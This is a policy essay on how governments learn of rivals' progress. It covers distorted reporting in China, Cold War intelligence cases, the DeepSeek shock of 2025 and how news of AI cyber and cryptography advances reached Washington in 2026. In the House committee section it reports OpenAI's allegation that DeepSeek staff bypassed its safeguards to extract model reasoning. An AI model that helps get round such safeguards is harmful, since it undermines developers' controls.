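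The officials mostly left information out of their reports instead of making it up, so they were hard to punish. They had sent regular reports, as the rules required. Most of the complaints stayed online, on sites the prefecture couldn't censor, so the province could have found them with enough staff. But Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding three years of strikes in posts on one social media platform would take 2,080 hours of work.

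The study covers one prefecture and one email account, and the province may have learned more by telephone or in person. Pan and Chen reply that such channels should have made concealment riskier and therefore rarer. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the prefecture's police and petition office, where people can complain in person, answer to the same local leaders.

Small omissions can add up. A report from a Chinese township has to pass through the county, the prefecture and the province before it reaches the center. If officials at all four levels each pass on 80% of the bad news that reaches them, the center receives only 41% of it (0.8⁴).

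### Growth figures, electricity and light

Wallace looked for false numbers instead of missing ones. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) is widely reported and affects officials' promotions, while few people notice electricity statistics. Wallace therefore subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth in 30 Chinese provinces from 2000 to 2009. The gap was about one percentage point larger in years when a province changed its party secretary or governor, even after controls for industrial growth and income.

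The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two points. Wallace also couldn't tell whether the outgoing leader inflated the figure to win a promotion or the new leader did it to look competent.

Some evidence supports China's official growth figures. The economist Thomas Rawski estimated that incomes in China grew by 5.7% in 1998, well below the official GDP growth of 7.8%. China Economic Quarterly (2014) notes that the estimate rose to 7.2% once statisticians revised their price data, and that later research using imports, tax revenues, electricity and bank loans largely confirmed the official rates of the late 1990s. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* says of Wallace's result that figures can be unreliable around a change of leaders without being biased over the longer run. Leaders who have to make decisions in a year when the figures are wrong would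 still be misinformed.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP growth with satellite images of lights at night, which usually become brighter as an economy grows and are hard to fake. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in brightness, an autocracy tends to report about 2.7% growth when a democracy would report 2%, an overstatement of roughly 35%. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute says the difference was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks. This suggests that the overstatement is deliberate rather than the result of some innocent difference between the economies, but 35% is an average and may not apply to China.

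The study uses figures that governments publish. A dictator may know the real numbers and be deceiving the public, so the study is weaker evidence than Wallace's about what officials tell their own leaders.

The most useful result for AI is that autocracies mostly inflate the parts of GDP that outsiders cannot verify, which are public investment and government consumption. Martinez explained in an interview that they avoid inflating international trade, because other countries can check it against their own records (Harris School of Public Policy, *Q&A Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, 2022).

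### How rulers try to get around their officials

Rulers know about these problems and have several ways to bypass the people who report to them. China's central authorities make surprise visits to local governments, have created phone apps that let citizens report corruption directly, and read social media. Pan and Chen cite research finding that posts that named an official and mentioned corruption predicted later charges by the central authorities.

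A field experiment suggests that local officials fear this kind of direct contact. Chen, Pan and Xu (2014), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent requests to 2,103 county governments, about a third of which responded to an ordinary request. Counties were more responsive when the writer threatened to complain to a higher level of government. But when a county answers a citizen to keep him from complaining, its superiors may learn less than if he had complained.

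Inspection teams can punish officials who hide things, if they know where to look. By December 2016, two years after the leak, Xi's anticorruption campaign had implicated none of the prefecture's senior officials. Some of the complaints may have been false, since the propaganda department didn't have to verify them, but the public accusations evidently weren't enough to bring a case.

Internal reference reports are another way to bypass officials, and the Xinhua reporter's warning about Covid was a frank example. The evidence for them consists of such cases, so it is hard to say how often leaders learn something from them that officials wanted to hide. They probably work best when the writer doesn't depend on the people described. Many AI experts lack that independence because they work for laboratories that want government money.

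A leader can also choose his own measures. According to an American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans when he ran Liaoning province. He trusted the last two because customers pay fees or interest on them. But substitute measures work only while officials have no reason to distort them. Around 2000, for example, after Beijing ordered small coal mines to close, official data understated how much coal the country was using.

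### Operation RYAN

A leader who fears a rival may get exaggerated bad news. In May 1981, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began Operation RYAN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack," to look for signs of such preparations.

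*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes some of the signs of preparation for war that KGB officers had to look for. Moscow expected hospitals to stockpile blood before a war, so it told the KGB's London station to monitor the price of donated blood, although British donors give blood for free. Officers also watched for lights burning late in government buildings and for the mass slaughter of cattle.

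Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Documents from East Germany's security service, the Stasi, support parts of this account. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, reports that the KGB created 300 posts for the operation and that by 1986 its catalog had grown to 292 indicators.

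A list of 292 indicators would produce alarms even if nobody were planning an attack. If each indicator had a 1% chance of appearing in any given month for an innocent reason, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one that month would be 1 − 0.99²⁹² ≈ 95%. An analyst would need to know how often each indicator appears when no attack is planned.

Fischer traces the worst-case approach to 1941, when Stalin rejected accurate warnings of the German invasion and then blamed his intelligence services for the disaster. After that, the KGB would have seen a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm, so it had reason to warn on weak evidence. A serious American threat also made the KGB more important.

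Historians disagree about whether the reports frightened Soviet leaders. Yuri Shvets, another former KGB officer, wrote that information from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. A former Soviet diplomat recalled seeing a secret KGB paper in late 1983 warning that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike. But Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from Eastern European archives that RYAN was still little more than a research project in 1983. In July 1981, only two months after the meeting with the KGB officers, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that America was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war."

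RYAN is therefore better evidence about the intelligence service than about the leader. Many officers doubted the signs they collected, and in 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by those signs. But the KGB continued the operation until November 1991, long after relations with Washington had improved.

### The Soviet answer to missile defense

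The Soviet arms industry saw an opportunity in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* reconstructs the internal debate from the papers of a Communist Party adviser on the defense industry.

The government had good technical advice early on. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons before about 2000. Velikhov also led a public group of scientists, including Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, who argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system for much less than America would spend to build it.

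The industry still got its program in July 1985, when the leadership approved two large research efforts on missile defense and space weapons. Many of the projects were years old, and the industry had added almost every Soviet satellite and launcher program, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably did this to get more reliable funding. The skeptics had helped by recommending more research on beam weapons in their own reports.

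According to Podvig, Soviet leaders who worried about a new arms race had no workable alternative in 1985. One began to emerge after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, when the Politburo asked for ways to counter an American missile defense. In 1987 it approved a set of relatively cheap measures, most of which used proven technology. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, so the defense had less time to hit them, or spin to spread the heat from a laser. Podvig credits these plans with giving Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions.

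The July 1985 decision was less foolish than it may sound, because it committed the country only to research, not deployment. The same two ministries also got the cheaper program, so the industry kept its role. But the skeptics' view took about four years to become policy, and did so only when it came with a detailed plan. An adviser who thinks a rival's AGI wouldn't be decisive may likewise need to show the leader how the country would cope with it.

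### The missile gap

Officials in a democracy can also overstate a rival's strength, as the American "missile gap" shows. In November 1959 Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 250 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 and 800 by mid-1963, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The intelligence agencies' joint estimate for 1961 was lower, at 140 to 200. In September 1961 the agencies cut that estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. A later estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian put the number of launchers deployed for the first Soviet model at four.

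The Air Force stood to receive much of the money for closing the gap, and its forecast was higher than the joint one. But its interests can't explain why the joint estimate was also far too high. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous." Howard Stoertz, who worked on them, explained in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986) that analysts had to search a huge territory to establish the size of the missile force, and the U-2 spy plane couldn't cover enough of it. Satellites couldn't either until after the change of presidents in 1961.

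President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the gap partly because he had seen secret U-2 photographs. He refused to show them to his opponents, who didn't believe his reassurances. Classified evidence can correct a president's belief but leave him under pressure from a public and Congress that haven't seen it.

### Slogans, targets and a rival's lead in AI

These studies predict that Chinese leaders hear too much good news about domestic AI. Local officials who report on the AI Plus program's 70% target for 2027 may have some freedom to decide what counts as using AI. Reporting on growth targets is already distorted. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes research finding that very few provinces reported growth just below their target and many reported it just above. If provincial AI figures for 2027 cluster slightly above 70%,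 that will suggest officials are distorting them in the same way. Beijing could check the figures against things people pay for, such as computing time, much as Li checked freight.

Officials also repeat what the leader has just said. After the Politburo's AI session in April 2025, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions, as Lingua Sinica reported. Zhejiang's party secretary, Wang Hao, promised a new computing power system and faster progress on "AI+." Such a public declaration of support is called *biaotai* in Chinese. A provincial leader would make one whether or not he believed in the policy, so Xi can learn almost nothing from it about what the official thinks of AI.

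The declarations can still affect what Xi hears later. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (April 2025) predicted that overenthusiastic local officials would back local AI companies with little regard for their long-term prospects. An official who has put public money into a company has a reason to describe it as a success.

The evidence is less clear on how officials report a rival's lead. In all three Cold War cases, the office that exaggerated the threat or demanded a large response stood to gain from it. But people remember these cases partly because the fears turned out to be excessive, and cases in which officials hid a rival's progress are harder to find. Stalin made the opposite mistake in 1941, when he dismissed warnings of a German attack. On balance, the evidence suggests that offices tend to exaggerate a rival's lead when they can use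 the threat to gain money or authority, and to hide it when it would count as their own failure.

Xi could therefore hear both kinds of distortion at once. A ministry in charge of Chinese AI may tell him that the country is catching up, while the military and the security service stress how dangerous American systems have become. The siloed institutions Jost describes would make it harder for anyone to notice that the two accounts conflict.

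AI differs from missiles and local corruption because outsiders can test many of the models. A minister who told Xi that a weak Chinese model had beaten the best American one would risk embarrassment within days. If officials behave like the governments in Martinez's study, they will be fairly careful about claims on released models and exaggerate more about unreleased models and future plans. They could also mislead without stating anything false, for example by reporting only the mathematics tests, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did well, and leaving out hacking, just as the prefecture left out complaints about itself.

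Testing can't settle every dispute about AGI. Analysts corrected the missile estimates within two years of Walsh's forecast because they could count launchers in satellite photographs. No photograph could prove to the KGB that America wasn't secretly planning an attack, and RYAN lasted ten years. Judging whether a rival's future AGI would be decisive is more like the KGB's problem, because the answer depends on a system that doesn't exist yet and on what its owners would do with it.

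## The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek became world-famous within a week in January 2025. Dated public sources already establish roughly when the U.S. and Chinese governments took notice, whereas historians waited decades for the records of Operation RYAN. Neither government has published a briefing on the company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model and a paper describing it |
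| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; its founder speaks at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang; Trump takes office |
| January 27 | American technology stocks plunge; Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" |
| January 28 | The White House announces that the NSC is looking into DeepSeek |
| January 29 | The leaders of the House committee on China write to the national security adviser |
| February 17 | The founder attends Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs |
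| April | The House committee publishes its report; the Politburo holds its study session on AI |

### Beijing meets the founder

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as comparable to leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had R1 released around noon on January 20 and then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang was hearing opinions there on the government's draft work report. Liang was one of nine speakers at the closed-door meeting, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. The others included a gymnast and a deputy director of the National Library.

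The premier met Liang a week before foreign investors reacted. Officials almost certainly invited him before DeepSeek released R1, so they probably knew of him from V3 or his earlier reputation.

It is less clear how much they had noticed. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* took the invitation as political recognition that DeepSeek was critical to Chinese AI. But Robin Li of the search company Baidu had attended a similar meeting a year earlier, so the organizers may simply have wanted someone from AI and chosen someone newer. The chief executive of MiniMax, another AI company, spoke at a later meeting, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

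Chinese officials recognized DeepSeek's progress before American investors did, but not before American specialists. Geopolitechs notes that OpenAI had suggested in December that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American company.

The official account of the meeting doesn't say what Liang told the premier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him telling an interviewer in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. If he repeated this to Li, the premier heard that chips were the bottleneck a week before foreign investors began to worry that AI might need fewer of them.

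There is less evidence about Xi. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) presents the February 17 meeting as an effort to encourage private companies. Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* lists the six entrepreneurs whom Xinhua named as speakers, and Liang is not among them. A social media account affiliated with state television listed him as a participant, as The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* also reported. Liang therefore attended, but no public evidence establishes that he spoke to Xi. DeepSeek had been world news for three weeks by then, so inviting him required no special foresight.

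Specialists disagreed about how much the episode changed in Beijing. Trivium China thought DeepSeek's success had pushed AI to the top of the technology agenda and expected a wave of government support. Loke, in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, read the April study session as a sign that DeepSeek's success had not changed the strategy. Both could be right if officials put more money into the plan they already had.

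### A president who had been reading

*Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the news reduced the value of American stocks by more than $1 trillion on January 27. Nvidia alone lost about $589 billion because investors began to doubt that AI would need so many of its chips.

That evening, Trump told House Republicans in Miami that he had "been reading" about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper method of AI, according to the official transcript (Trump, 2025, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*). He didn't mention a briefing. He may still have had one, but the omission suggests that the press reached him at least as effectively as his intelligence agencies did.

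Trump's reaction was calmer than the headlines. He said that "nobody really knows" whether the story was true, and he repeatedly called it a positive development because American companies could get the same result for less money. He also called it a wake-up call for "our industries," but in his remarks on DeepSeek he didn't mention AGI, the Chinese military or the balance of power. He had heard about DeepSeek in a week when it was mainly a story about share prices, and he talked about it as a business matter. The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* also observed that the security implications drew less attention at first.

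Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but he also expressed doubt about the story and said cheaper AI was good news. TechNode's *US investigates DeepSeek over national security concerns* (2025) repeated his "wake-up call" remark but left out both the doubt and the good news. March and Simon would have expected the caveats to disappear before the story reached the president, but Trump's own caveat was lost in coverage of what he said.

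The next day the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the NSC was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). Reuters reported that Leavitt did not say what the review would involve or whether any action would follow. The review's findings do not appear to be public. The NSC was poorly placed to conduct it because the White House had sent home 160 of the council's specialists six days earlier.

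People around the president quickly cited DeepSeek as support for policies they already favored. David Sacks argued that it showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's AI safety rules, which Sacks thought had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive rules for AI companies.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, drew a different lesson in a letter to National Security Adviser Michael Waltz. It said DeepSeek's model made extensive use of Nvidia's H20, a chip that export controls did not yet cover, and asked Waltz to consider the benefits of restricting it. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says V3 was trained on a different chip, the H800. DeepSeek may well have used H20s for other work, such as running its models for customers,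 but the letter gave Waltz a questionable account of how the company trained its model.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the company that had lost the most from the news, discussed AI with Trump that Friday, within four days of the news. The Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* notes that the White House had arranged the meeting weeks before, so it was not a response to the crisis.

### Was there a warning?

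No public document shows that an American intelligence agency warned Biden or Trump about DeepSeek before January 27. The classified record might contain such a warning.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* makes the fullest case that the intelligence agencies fell short. Senior policymakers from both administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that nobody had explained DeepSeek's achievements to them. But the signs were available. Chinese media had published detailed profiles of the company in 2023 that covered its pursuit of AGI, and the private research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) toward computing power.

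This case benefits from hindsight, since an analyst in 2024 would have had to pick DeepSeek out of a large industry. The article also argues for a bigger technology intelligence office, which a failure would help to justify. Officials can also claim to be surprised by something they were told and ignored.

According to the article, intelligence analysts faced heavy paperwork before they could contact American technology companies, because their agencies treated such contact as intelligence collection. The paperwork made it hard for analysts to consult the people best able to judge a Chinese model.

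Some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. In a letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Senator Ted Budd (2025) cited a later report that staff used it for days before the department blocked it. Neither account is evidence that anyone gave a warning, since employees could have tried the chatbot without telling anyone what it meant for national security.

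In the week of the market fall, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says," according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Warner received classified briefings and would have been one of the first outside the White House to hear if the agencies had reached a firm judgment. His question suggests they had not, though he may have known more than he could discuss in public.

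The best-documented forecast came from OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, who works there, recalled that before the company released its first reasoning model in 2024, her team told senior officials, including some at the NSC and the Energy Department, that OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek arrived five months later. OpenAI was about right on the length of its lead, but Mulligan said it had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. An official who heard the estimate in 2024 could easily have assumed that the competitors were American and that China was much further behind.

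The timing made a surprise more likely. R1 came out at noon in Beijing on January 20, which was 11 p.m. on January 19 in Washington, about 13 hours before Biden left office. Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that several intelligence leaders had understood AI well, but that Biden's team was gone three months after the memorandum meant to spread this understanding.

The agencies didn't need a spy to learn about DeepSeek's methods. A new algorithm is normally hard to detect from outside, but DeepSeek had published its methods in December, along with the V3 model itself. A well-informed adviser could have summarized V3 for Biden or for Trump's transition team about a month before the market fell.

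### What $5.6 million paid for

Much of the shock came from the idea that DeepSeek had built a leading model for about $5.6 million. The figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplies hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | Hours on one H800 chip | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
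| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips at once, so the first stage took about 54 days. The total covers only the final, official training of V3. The paper explicitly excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The total also omits salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

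Failed and discarded attempts can cost a lot. The team behind the American model Olmo 3 declined to give a single dollar figure for the cost. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team tried four settings for one step, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to find the best. That search used 36,864 chip hours (4 × 256 × 36), about seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's fine-tuning, and an account of only the final run would leave out most of those hours.

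Still, the number for the final run is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate the computing that a model like V3 should need, and got about 2.5 million chip hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper chip time. V3 was efficient, but its training cost was consistent with what researchers already knew.

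The fairest comparison is with a model whose developer also published its chip hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips. DeepSeek's V3 took about an eleventh as many, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judged it at least as good. This was a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't mean that a laboratory starting from nothing could match OpenAI for $6 million.

The figure changed as people repeated it:

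- On January 28, 2025, Meyer attached it to R1 instead of V3, though he did warn readers that it excluded research and experiments.
- Trump dropped the number altogether and contrasted the cheap Chinese method with spending "billions and billions," which is what companies were investing in whole data centers and not in one training run.
- *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) set $5–6 million beside roughly $100 million for GPT-4o, without explaining whether the two figures covered the same things.
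- In an example from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), the 2.788 million hours had become 2,788 million. An AI fact-checker caught this thousandfold error, then wrongly added that DeepSeek's paper had never reported the dollar figure. The human reviewer marked the checker's judgment as correct.

DeepSeek stated the limits of its figure in the same paragraph as the figure itself, and the claim could become exaggerated without anyone lying. Geopolitechs had called the figure "merely the tip of the iceberg" around the time R1 came out, so the correction was available before the market fell, but it was much less exciting than the claim.

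### The House committee's report

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which had earlier written to Waltz, published a longer report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its main findings were that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China, that the app's answers followed Chinese censorship, that the company had very likely copied American models, and that it seemed to rely on tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips.

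The copying accusation concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI could see evidence on its own servers that outsiders couldn't, but it also stood to gain if Congress believed its new rival had stolen from it.

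The finding on chips rested on a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 chips. Half were H20s, which the committee's January letter had described as outside the controls. Another 10,000 were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China at the time.

The report opens with an unnamed American AI executive, who dismissed claims of an 18-month American lead and put it "closer to three months." Readers can't tell what the executive was comparing or stood to gain. Three months was a defensible figure for reasoning models, since R1 appeared four months after the o1 preview and just over one month after o1's full release, but it was a poor guide to AI in general. The copying allegation makes the figure harder still to interpret, because a company that learns from a rival's model may stay close behind without being able to overtake it.

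Near the end of its report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that AI in an adversary's hands "may prove to be a decisive advantage before a conflict starts." It recommended that national security agencies monitor China's progress toward AGI, include AI in their war games and make contingency plans. Such plans are sensible even if a decisive advantage from AGI is unlikely. But the report's evidence concerns privacy, censorship, copying and chips, and none of it supports the claim that AI could decide a war. Placing that claim after an alarming account of DeepSeek gave it more force, despite the word "may."

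The Chinese side may also have amplified the shock. The committee cites research by Graphika, a social media analysis company, which found that accounts linked to China celebrated R1's release. Worried American officials and proud Chinese account holders both had reason to make DeepSeek sound impressive.

### The first readings a year later

The early warnings that China had caught up look exaggerated. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones, especially in hacking and software engineering. Officials who had dismissed Chinese companies as imitators were also wrong, because V3's efficiency came partly from new methods that other researchers could study and reuse.

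Investors' first conclusion, that cheap training had made chips less important, turned out to be the least accurate. If it had been right, Nvidia's value should have stayed down, but by late 2025 the company was worth $5 trillion, as Jordan Schneider mentioned in his ChinaTalk interview with Buchanan. Trump had hoped that companies would spend less, but they did not.

Several people who did not rush to a conclusion did better. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer in January 2025 that export controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might take another year or two to have their full effect. DeepSeek's success was therefore weak evidence that the controls had failed. This answer would have frustrated a president who wanted to know quickly whether to keep them.

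Both leaderships learned of DeepSeek quickly once it was famous. China's leaders had a small head start because they had met the founder, while Washington took notice when share prices fell. Share prices can alert leaders within hours, but they reflect expected profits, so a Chinese advance that mattered greatly for war but little for Nvidia's sales might not have reached Trump for weeks.

### Close is not the same as decisive

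DeepSeek gave American leaders good reason to think that China was closer than they had assumed. It gave them very little evidence on whether AGI would be decisive, because a Chinese company could have matched o1 cheaply whether or not it would be. If anything, it was evidence that the first state to build AGI would not have a lasting advantage. Robert Trager of Oxford told Meyer that the market was falling because people thought a "fast follower" could capture many of the gains. If followers can catch up in a few months at low cost, the leader has little time to use its lead.

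The news could still make a leader act as though AGI had become more dangerous. Suppose a president puts the chance that AGI would be decisive at 20%, and the chance that China would get there first at 10%. If the two are independent, the chance that China gains a decisive advantage is 2%. If the president raises the estimate of China's chance of being first to 30% because of DeepSeek, that 2% triples to 6%, even though the president still puts the chance that AGI would be decisive at 20%. An outsider who saw the White House respond with new urgency could wrongly conclude that the president's belief in AGI had grown stronger.

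Some people in Washington already held that belief before DeepSeek was well known. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, according to The Washington Times. Later alarm also had sources other than DeepSeek. In July 2025 the House Intelligence Committee's *The Global AI Race Is Moving Much Faster Than Many Think* (2025) warned that leading laboratories might soon achieve AI that improves itself. The committee's chairman had just come from a briefing by industry experts.

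The same news should have reassured leaders in Beijing who feared that America would reach AGI alone, because they now had a Chinese company that could follow within months, even under export controls. They could feel safer and still believe that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate the other.

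## How news of American AI advances reached the White House in 2026

Washington learned of DeepSeek through share prices, but in 2026 officials learned of two important advances from the American companies that made them. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was better than human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Later in the year, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in some of the mathematics that protects the internet.

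### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic was badly placed to warn this White House. In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, the company had wanted assurance that its technology would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. In February, during the dispute, Trump tried to stop every federal agency from using Anthropic's chatbot and wrote that his administration "will not do business with them again!" Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also tried to declare the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge blocked Trump's directive in March.

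Early in April, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models, according to Horizon. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and let only selected customers use it. The same day, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17. She also joined meetings with the company and Bessent about how to respond.

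Vance had seemed unlikely to ask such questions. In early 2025 he told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety," according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

Some people in the industry suspected that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was a marketing ploy. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, considered that possibility on his podcast and decided that this warning was "more on the real side." He reasoned that as a model gets better at programming, it also gets better at finding bugs and combining them into a working attack. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation and called Mythos a "step up," but described it as able to exploit systems with weak security, a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said Mythos was not a "special model." He expected other companies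 to match it within months, and Chinese models that anyone could download to match it within a year and a half.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, so the White House could no longer treat the danger as one company's problem. It was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios reported that some officials wanted the government to see models before release but not be able to block them. The order Trump signed on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, was close to what these officials wanted, though it left the sharing of models voluntary.

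### Why the news went through the Treasury

The Treasury had very little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026, but it is responsible for the security of the financial system, and banks run on the kind of software that Mythos could attack. Bessent could therefore gather within hours the people most exposed to the danger. Anthropic had also invited JPMorgan Chase, among other companies, to use the model to find and fix weaknesses, so Bessent had at least one possible source in finance who didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description.

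The other routes were also working poorly. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, and the NSC had lost most of its specialists the year before. A source told Axios that people saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, and another said companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted Bessent. Wiles, who seldom dealt with AI policy, was receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial sector and helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

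In June, Amazon used the same route to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic, taking them to Bessent although he doesn't oversee the testing of AI models. That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, in a confrontation that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. So the administration was also hearing about one company's models from another company, which may have had commercial reasons for raising concerns.

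The June order made part of this informal role formal. The Treasury now leads a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find weaknesses in software and decide which repairs should go out first. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do this work or how much capacity they had. The department's central AI office deals mostly with the Treasury's own use of AI. Bessent can bring a warning to the president quickly, but he probably has to rely on other agencies and the companies to tell him whether it is true.

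### The flaws in encryption

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that would take an attacker too long to solve. A weakness is a shortcut that makes one of these problems easier, though a small shortcut may not be useful in practice. Governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

The AI companies told the government about their advances months before they told the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken the encryption in general use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

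According to a New York Times account summarized in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA then asked the two companies to pause this research and wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Anthropic has held back such research since October and Google since November, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it.

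The public heard about all this in one confusing week. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. Eight technology companies backed the call. Yet the NSA and two other agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Many people assumed the warning was about Monday's paper.

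The discovery was separate from Anthropic's research. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned other algorithms, which are in use today. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse expected only governments to be able to exploit it. The British agency did not change its own timetable, under which the most important systems are due to switch by the end of 2030.

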